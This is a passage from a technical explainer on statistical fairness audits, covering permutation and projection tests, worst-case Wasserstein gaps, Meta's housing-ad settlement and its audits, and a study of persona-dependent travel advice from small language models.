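Their fairness condition, strong demographic parity, is weaker than its name suggests. As written, it applies both groups' treatment rules to the same set of features, so a rule that ignores group membership always passes. The lender who approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B would pass, because the same cut-off applies to everyone.

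### Comparison with a permutation test

For one condition and two groups, Si and colleagues note that an auditor could use a permutation test or Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages. In large samples, the projection test gives nearly the same answer. With two groups of equal size, closing a small gap $G$ in approval rates takes an average move of $G^2/(8f)$, so the test rejects when

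$$N\,\frac{G^2}{8f}\;>\;3.84\,\frac{p(1-p)}{2f}.$$

The density $f$ cancels, leaving $|G|>1.96\times 2\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The right-hand side is 1.96 standard errors of the gap, the usual threshold for comparing two rates. The model's weights cancel in the same way for linear regression.

A permutation test needs only the decisions and the group labels. The projection test for decisions also needs each person's distance to the decision boundary and an estimate of how many people are near it. These distances are easy to calculate for a linear model but hard for a neural network, and an auditor without access to the model may not be able to get them.

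Li and colleagues report simulations in which their test had more power than a permutation test once there were more than 90 people, though the permutation test did slightly better on small differences. Their test also passed fair models more often. A permutation test at the 5% level flags 5% of fair models by design, so a test that flags fewer at the same level is just more conservative. Their simplified threshold for linear regression may make the test more conservative still, because it uses the average squared prediction. Adding 10 to every prediction would raise the threshold without changing the gap between the groups. Their general formula doesn't have this problem.

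The projection test's main advantage is that it can handle several conditions at once, such as the two in equalised odds. But an auditor can also do this with a permutation test, reshuffling group labels among people with the same true outcome and recording the larger of the two gaps each time, measured in standard errors. Si and colleagues also provide a version of the projection test that checks whether a gap is within a chosen tolerance, though a confidence interval for the gap shows this more directly.

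### The worst gap within a radius

Neither kind of test says what will happen if next year's applicants are different. Ehyaei and colleagues call a model ε-Wasserstein distributionally fair if the gap between groups is at most $\varepsilon$ in every population within a distance $\delta$ of the audit sample:

$$\max_{Q:\;W(\hat P,Q)\le\delta}\big|\text{gap}(Q)\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

There are infinitely many such populations, but the maximum can still be computed. The ground metric again fixes everyone's group and true outcome, so the gap is a sum of separate contributions from individuals. A person's contribution changes only if their decision flips, so only their distance to the decision boundary matters. Because the total movement is limited, the auditor finds the maximum by sorting the possible flips and first taking those that widen the gap most per unit of movement. The algorithm,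 DRUNE, uses the model's actual decisions rather than replacing them with smooth probabilities. For a neural network, the slow step is finding the nearest point on the decision boundary for each person.

The meaning of the radius $\delta$ depends on the version of the distance. If $\delta$ limits how far any one person can move, only people within $\delta$ of the cut-off can cross it. If it limits the average move, as W1 does, a few people can move much further than $\delta$ while the rest stay put. The table shows both cases for the lender in the example, with a radius of 1 thousand.

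| Groups | Actual gap | Worst gap, nobody moves more than 1 thousand | Worst gap, average move of 1 thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 points | 42 points | 68 points |
| A and C | 0 points | 4.5 points | 42 points |

A lender with perfect parity between groups A and C could thus have a gap of 42 points after an average income change of 1 thousand. In this worst case, refused people near the cut-off in group A get raises, and approved people near it in group C get pay cuts. Real income changes rarely differ this sharply between groups.

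The worst case is much worse when one group is small. Ehyaei and colleagues show that when nobody can move more than $\delta$, the gap can grow by at most the share of all people within $\delta$ of the boundary, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If 2% of people are that close and the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, the gap can grow by at most 20 percentage points.

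### Sampling error and resampling

The radius can also allow for sampling error. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if the sample is large enough, a radius on the order of $1/\sqrt N$ makes the worst gap within it at least as large as the true gap, with high probability. A radius large enough to include the true population would have to be very large when there are many features. The paper also bounds how much the method can overstate unfairness. The worst gap around the sample is at most the worst gap around the true population with a radius larger by $\alpha/\sqrt N$.

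The constant $\alpha$ depends on the required confidence. It also depends on the number and range of the model's parameters, because the guarantee covers every model of the same type at once. This is useful during training, before the developer has chosen a model. An auditor with one finished model can allow for sampling error with an ordinary confidence interval. For two groups of 1,000 people with approval rates near 50%, that interval extends about 4 percentage points either side of the measured difference in approval rates.

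To show how unstable ordinary fairness measurements are, Ehyaei and colleagues drew 1,000 people at random from each of eight datasets, 10,000 times. They either trained a new model on each sample or kept one model and only recomputed its fairness. The results varied widely in both cases, especially on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit. Much of this variation is to be expected. With a fixed model, two groups of 500 and approval rates of 50%, 95% of measured gaps fall within about 6 percentage points of the true gap. If one group has only 100 of the 1,000 people, the range widens to about 10 points either side.

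In a second experiment on HELOC, they trained a support vector machine 10,000 times, each time on 1,000 people, and computed the worst gap with a radius of 0.01. This worst gap usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset, as the theory predicts. Any large enough radius would produce that result, so an auditor also needs to know how much larger the worst gap is.

### Choosing the radius and the ground metric

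A radius of 0.01 can't be interpreted without the ground metric. For example, if the auditor halves the weight on income, a radius of 1 allows an average income change of 2 thousand instead of 1 thousand, and the worst gap between groups A and C rises from 42 to 60 points.

An auditor can set the radius by measuring past change, for example the distance between last year's applicants and this year's within each group. The auditor should use the same metric and version of the distance as in the test, and subtract what sampling error alone would produce. Alternatively, the auditor can report the smallest radius at which the worst gap reaches an agreed limit. For groups A and C, an average change of only 0.22 thousand could produce a gap of 20 points. Readers can then judge whether such a change is likely, and can directly compare two models audited with the same metric.

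The metric matters less for the projection test. Taskesen and colleagues warn that switching to a different metric can change the outcome, but reweighting the features doesn't change it for a linear or logistic model whose features can take any value. Reweighting multiplies everyone's distance to the boundary by the same factor, which scales the statistic and the threshold equally. The outcome can change if the boundary is curved or if some features are categories with a fixed distance between them.

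Taskesen and colleagues also say that nobody should be allowed to tune the metric to get a favourable result. The same rule should apply to the radius in a worst-case audit, because a company that chooses its own radius can make the worst-case gap as close to the measured gap as it likes.

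## Two audits: housing advertisements at Meta and advice from language models

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over housing advertisements, and the two sides settled the same day. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms chose who saw these advertisements partly by characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex, according to the department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* describes the case as the federal government's first against algorithmic bias under that act. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and agreed to build a system that would keep a distance between two distributions small for most housing advertisements.

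Advertisers on Meta choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Meta then decides which of those people see it. Each time a space opens on someone's screen, Meta holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the advertisement's quality and Meta's estimate of how likely the person is to click. A landlord who aims an advertisement at everyone in a city can therefore reach mostly one sex or race without intending to.

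### How Meta computes the gap

Earlier sections compared the incomes or scores of two groups, whereas Meta compares the shares of each sex or race in two audiences for the same advertisement. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone who saw this advertisement. The settlement calls the gap between them "variance", a use of the word unrelated to its statistical meaning.

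Meta measures both audiences in impressions, where one impression is one showing of an advertisement to one user. Each eligible user counts in proportion to the impressions they received from all advertisers in those 30 days. If women make up half of the eligible users but received 58% of the impressions, the eligible share of women is 58%. With $e_g$ as group $g$'s eligible share and $d_g$ as its share of this advertisement's impressions,

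$$\text{variance}=\tfrac12\sum_g|e_g-d_g| .$$

Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race or ethnicity in four categories. Suppose an advertisement has these shares:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Delivered | 70% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Difference (points) | +10 | −7 | −5 | +2 |

The absolute differences add up to 24 points, and the variance is half of that, 12%. At least 12% of the impressions would have to go to people in other categories for the two audiences to match.

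Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) calls the measure Earth Mover's Distance, or the Wasserstein metric, but gives the formula for TV. The two are equal here because any two different categories are treated as a distance of 1 apart. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues call the measure "shuffle distance" and define it as half the sum of the absolute differences.

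The choice of cost affects the distance for race, but not for the ranking of advertisements by sex, where only one kind of move exists. If Meta had numbered the racial categories 1 to 4 in the order of the table and used the differences between the numbers as costs, the distance would be 15%. Swapping the numbers for Black and Hispanic would make it 17%. Both orders are arbitrary, so a cost of 1 for every move is the right choice.

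### What a limit of 10% allows

The settlement sets two limits on variance, 10% and 5%. Suppose women are half of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the impressions. The variance is then 10%. Women receive 0.8 times their eligible share and men 1.2 times theirs, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule. At a variance of 5%, the ratio is 0.82, which would pass.

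The limit is much looser for small groups. If Black users are 12% of the eligible audience and receive 2% of the impressions, the variance is again 10%, although they receive a sixth of their proportional share. An auditor who cares about a particular minority should report the ratio of its delivered share to its eligible share as well as the distance.

Meta has to keep only a minimum share of advertisements, called coverage, within the limits. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on this minimum in January 2023, and it rose in steps during that year. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked compliance every four months. Its report of 30 October 2024 covers advertisements from May to August 2024.

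| Variance | Required, 300 or more impressions | Achieved | Required, over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race or ethnicity, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, but about one advertisement in six still had a racial variance above 10%, and over a third were above 5%. Coverage had improved since the start. For race at the 5% limit, among advertisements with at least 300 impressions, it was 52.1% in early 2023, and Guidehouse reported 57.6% for May to August and 58.8% for September to December. Meta came closest to missing a target in that last period, when 81.3% of advertisements met the 10% limit for race and the target was 80.1%.

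Some of the failures are probably due to chance. If Meta showed an advertisement 300 times to people drawn at random from an audience that is half women, the variance for sex would exceed 5% about one time in twelve. With 1,000 impressions, this would happen about one time in 600. Four categories produce more chance variation than two, which may partly explain why the targets for race are lower.

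### Guidehouse's checks

Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every advertisement and got the same coverage as Meta to the last decimal. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse worked from impression counts that Meta had supplied, already added up by group.

The estimate of race strongly affects the result. Meta uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and postcode with census data to give a probability for each race. If the probability for one race is above 50%, Meta counts the person in that group. To protect privacy, Meta then adds random noise to the group totals.

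In the first of the reports, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), Guidehouse tested both choices on artificial data in which the same people saw the same advertisements each time.

| Method | Average variance | Advertisements within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cut-off, no noise | 5.0% | 54.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% cut-off, Meta's noise | 6.7% | 32.9% | 85.3% |
| 60% cut-off, no noise | 9.3% | 12.9% | 59.5% |

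The noise made compliance look worse, so it would not normally have helped Meta. It could also drastically change a single advertisement's result. One advertisement's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on identical data. A higher cut-off makes each assignment more reliable but leaves more people unassigned, and Meta omits their impressions from the calculation for race.

Guidehouse accepted the 50% cut-off as standard practice, but the figures show that the targets are meaningful only for Meta's own method. Another platform that reported 60% coverage with a different cut-off could be doing better or worse than Meta.

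In late 2023, a software fault often made Meta's samples of the eligible audience smaller than intended. Only 89.8% of the samples had at least three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse concluded that the largest possible effect on coverage was smaller than the margin by which Meta had passed.

### Meta's reasons and method

Timmaraju and colleagues give two reasons for comparing the actual audience with the eligible one. The eligible audience doesn't depend on Meta's ranking algorithms, and Meta already restricts how advertisers can target housing advertisements, so a gap between the two audiences suggests that the algorithms caused it. The eligible audience also reflects what the advertiser wants, so the advertisements stay relevant to the people who see them. But any disparity in the advertiser's own targeting becomes part of the baseline, so a landlord who advertises only in a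 mostly white suburb could have a variance of zero.

They also link the measure to two common definitions of fairness. If the targeting criteria count as a qualification for seeing the advertisement, equal delivery within the eligible audience is a form of equal opportunity. If the criteria only roughly describe who might be interested, equal delivery is closer to statistical parity.

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) changes the bids. Each housing advertisement enters the auction with

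$$\text{total bid}=\text{advertiser's bid}\times\text{multiplier}+\text{quality} .$$

The multiplier rises when showing the advertisement to this user would probably reduce the advertisement's variance. Meta chose the upward multiplier so that it would put an advertisement first in the auction about 40% of the time. A second version also uses a downward multiplier, which would put the advertisement last about 85% of the time.

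In a two-week test on real users, the upward multiplier alone cut the share of advertisements with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. Using both multipliers cut it by 76% for sex and 54% for race, compared with 92% and 68% in Meta's simulations. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the demands of running the system live and to the simulator's simplified auctions.

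The system does not receive any individual's sex or race. It receives an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user's activity, and Meta leaves out features that directly state or derive from sex or race. Racial variance still fell, so the embedding must carry information about race, because otherwise the system could not have selected which bids to raise.

### The outside evaluation

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, criticise both the settlement's terms and Meta's system. Their main objection to the terms is that these count impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women receive equal numbers of impressions. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is then zero, whereas counting people would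 make it 49%.

Coverage has a similar weakness, because an advertisement with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. The racial target lets 19% of advertisements exceed the 10% limit, and Meta could in principle choose the largest ones for that 19%. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of the impressions, compared with 19% for a random selection. They have no evidence that Meta favours large advertisers in this way, but they recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would prevent this.

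Third, they object that Meta could pass by levelling down, that is, by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group without reaching more in the other. The variance depends only on shares, so halving every group's impressions leaves it unchanged.

The researchers then tested the system from outside, as ordinary advertisers. They ran each advertisement twice, once declared as housing, which turns the system on, and once undeclared. Meta may reject housing advertisements that lack the declaration, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. Each run lasted 24 hours on a $20 budget. The target lists came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. The researchers repeated every test on three audiences, for race and for sex, which gave 36 pairs.

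Without the system, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The sex variance was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 advertisements without the system.

Outsiders can't see the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery of all the advertisements that used the system. Because the advertisements were compared with their own average, Meta's variance would have looked low even if the system had steered towards the wrong target. The result still shows that the system delivers very different advertisements, including one for a hair product and one for golf, to a similar mix of people.

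The findings on cost don't depend on that estimate. With the system on, advertisers reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the same budget and paid 12.0% more per person. In four of the six tests with the hair-product advertisement, which tends to reach Black women, the number of people reached fell in both of the groups compared. Declared housing advertisements therefore had a more even but smaller audience.

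Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that Meta volunteered to extend the changes to employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement doesn't cover. Imana and colleagues checked this with the hair-product advertisement on three audiences.

| How the advertiser declared it | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| Undeclared | 60–65% |
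| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Based on these figures, the voluntary version does much less than the required one. The figures come from a single advertisement and a small sample, but the pattern was the same for all three audiences.

To find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable, the researchers divided the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and ran a separate campaign for each. In most of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, since some groups cost more to reach. Housing advertisers couldn't run these campaigns themselves, because the settlement bars targeting options based on protected characteristics. Meta could run them using the race estimates it already makes.

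All of these campaigns were tiny, so they can't show how Meta's system treats an advertiser who spends millions. That case matters most for the objection about coverage.

### The settlement after June 2026

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its copy of the court docket in November 2025. That copy has no entries after January 2023, so neither side had asked the court for an extension by November 2025. If the settlement ended on schedule, Meta no longer has to meet the coverage targets or report on them, although the Fair Housing Act still applies.

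The Justice Department seems unlikely to seek a similar agreement soon, given its June 2026 opinion against disparate-impact rules in employment. As long as Meta lets advertisers choose whether to declare an advertisement, auditors can still test the system with paired advertisements, as Imana and colleagues did.

### Transport advice from language models

A chatbot's answers are text, so an audit has no approval rate to compare. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested whether four small language models give different travel advice to different people. The models were Mistral Nemo 12B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano.

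Each question came from one of 12 invented personas, who gave their age, gender, race and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The personas asked about cycling and walking safety, public transport, driving in bad weather, and congestion pricing. Each model answered each persona 30 times on each topic, for a total of 5,760 answers.

Two other language models then scored every answer from 0 to 4 on eight qualities: caution, acknowledgement of risk, language about equity, technical detail, practicality, hedging, mention of specific places and mention of costs, so each answer became a point with eight coordinates. For each model and topic, Rafe and Das computed W2 between the sets of points for each pair of personas and averaged the 66 distances.

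This average was 1.81 for Gemini and Claude, 1.61 for GPT and 1.57 for Mistral. If two personas differed only by an equal shift on all eight qualities, a W2 of 1.81 would mean a shift of about 0.64 points on each. Congestion pricing produced the largest distances and driving in bad weather the smallest. Rafe and Das suggest that advice on contested policies depends more on who is asking than factual safety advice does.

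### Whether 30 answers are enough

These figures come from too few answers to estimate how far the personas' advice differs. With eight features, W2 between samples converges so slowly that halving the error takes about 256 times as many answers. Two sets of 30 answers would differ even if the model ignored the persona.

For a rough estimate, suppose the scores on the eight qualities vary independently of one another, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. An answer would then typically be more than 1.1 away from its nearest counterpart in the other set. The matching can't pair answers more closely than their nearest counterparts, so W2 would be above 1.1 even with no persona effect. This is well over half of the averages reported for the four models.

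Rafe and Das also calculated W2 with the shortcut formula for normal distributions, which needs only the averages, spreads and correlations of the scores. The results were about 47% lower than the exact ones, a gap they attributed to the coarse scoring scale. Chance may explain much of the gap. Under the same assumptions, the shortcut would put two identical groups about 0.66 apart, at least 40% less than the exact calculation would. The lowest published shortcut figure is 0.65, for Mistral on bad weather.

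The published confidence intervals point to the same problem. All four shortcut estimates for bad weather fall below their own 95% intervals.

| Model | Estimate for bad weather | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.110 | 1.139–1.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.037 | 1.055–1.249 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.920 | 0.960–1.158 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.648 | 0.733–0.983 |

The same happens in 9 of the 16 combinations of topic and model. Rafe and Das computed the intervals by bootstrap, resampling answers within each persona. As with W1 between two samples from group A, this pushes the values up, so the intervals are too high, and the estimates probably are too.

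Noise also distorts the ranking. A model whose answers vary more between attempts will have larger measured distances between personas, even if it treats them all alike. Gemini's and Claude's answers may just vary more than Mistral's. A permutation test on the 360 answers for each topic and model would separate this noise from real differences between personas without collecting new answers.

The comparison of average scores is much more reliable because it pools 480 answers per persona and covers one quality at a time. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, each average has a standard error of about 0.05. Answers to the urban, nonbinary, minority teenager scored 0.42 points above the overall average for language about equity, and answers to the urban white teenage girl scored 0.26 points below it. For mentioning specific places, answers to a rural white senior woman scored 0.42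 points above average, and answers to an urban minority man scored 0.40 points below. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is harder to say whether they are unfair. A rural user may need more local detail, and an answer that repeats a user's description of themselves could get a higher equity score without giving different advice. The effects of age and location are also hard to separate, because three of the four senior personas live in the countryside but only one of the four adult personas does.

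### Synthetic crash records

Researchers sometimes replace real crash records with synthetic ones. In the same study, Rafe and Das used MMD to test whether the real and synthetic records have the same distribution within each year. Their real data were 110,001 fatal US crashes from 2020, 2023 and 2024. For each test they drew up to 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic records, computed MMD within each year using a Gaussian kernel and the median rule, and combined the yearly values.

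One generator builds records one variable at a time with decision trees. It overproduced the most common categories, and the test rejected it on the full records and on each of four safety variables, such as weather and light. Another generator, a Gaussian copula, reproduces each variable's distribution and the rank correlations between variables. It passed on each of the four safety variables, with p-values from 0.13 to 0.93, and had a p-value of 0.105 on the full records.

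Rafe and Das call the copula's result borderline. It is at most a weak sign that the variables combine differently in the synthetic data. The test used only a small part of the records, so a larger sample could settle the question. Rafe and Das report p-values below 0.001 for the decision trees, but 200 reshuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.005, and the 100 used for single variables can't give one below about 0.01. The decision trees would still fail the test at these higher values.

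Rafe and Das then combined the W2 results, the MMD results and a survey of public attitudes to AI into one risk index, and sorted the combinations of model and topic into tiers. Changing the weights of the three parts moved 75% of the combinations into a different tier. They therefore advise regulators to use the continuous index instead of the tiers, but the index depends on the same weights.

### Turning text and images into numbers

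Any distance between texts or images depends on how they are turned into numbers, which the transport audit did with a scoring rubric. The rubric scored caution, acknowledgement of risk and hedging separately, but these overlap, so a more careful tone may raise all three. If it raises each by one point, W2 rises to about 1.73, while leaving out the cost of a toll might lower only one score by a point, for a W2 of 1. Merging the three careful qualities into one score could change how the models rank on the same answers.

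Rafe and Das used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among the scorers. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.42 for caution, 0.13 for equity language and −0.35 for technical detail. The negative value means the scorers disagreed more than they would by chance, but W2 still gives technical detail the same weight as caution.

With an embedding, the auditor does not have to choose qualities by hand. A neural network turns each text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the auditor computes W2 or MMD on those lists. The network's training determines what counts as similar. "Your application was approved" and "Your application was not approved" share nearly all their words, and many embeddings place them close together, even though this is the difference a fairness auditor most needs to detect. With lists this long, MMD is usually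 safer than W2, though its tests lose power.

The measured distance between two sets of photographs also depends on the network used to represent them. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a collection of face images represents two ethnic groups equally well, and photographers took one group's portraits in a studio and the other's outdoors. A network trained to label everyday scenes responds strongly to lighting and background, so it would give a large distance. A network trained to recognise individuals should largely ignore both, because it learns from images of the same person in many settings, so it might give a small one. The large distance would reveal a real flaw in the collection, but it wouldn't show that the faces differ.

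An auditor can test an embedding before relying on it by making changes whose importance is known. In a set of loan letters, the auditor could reverse the decision in some and only reword others, then check that the reversals produce the larger distance. If they don't, the embedding is unsuitable for that audit, even if it performs well on other tasks.
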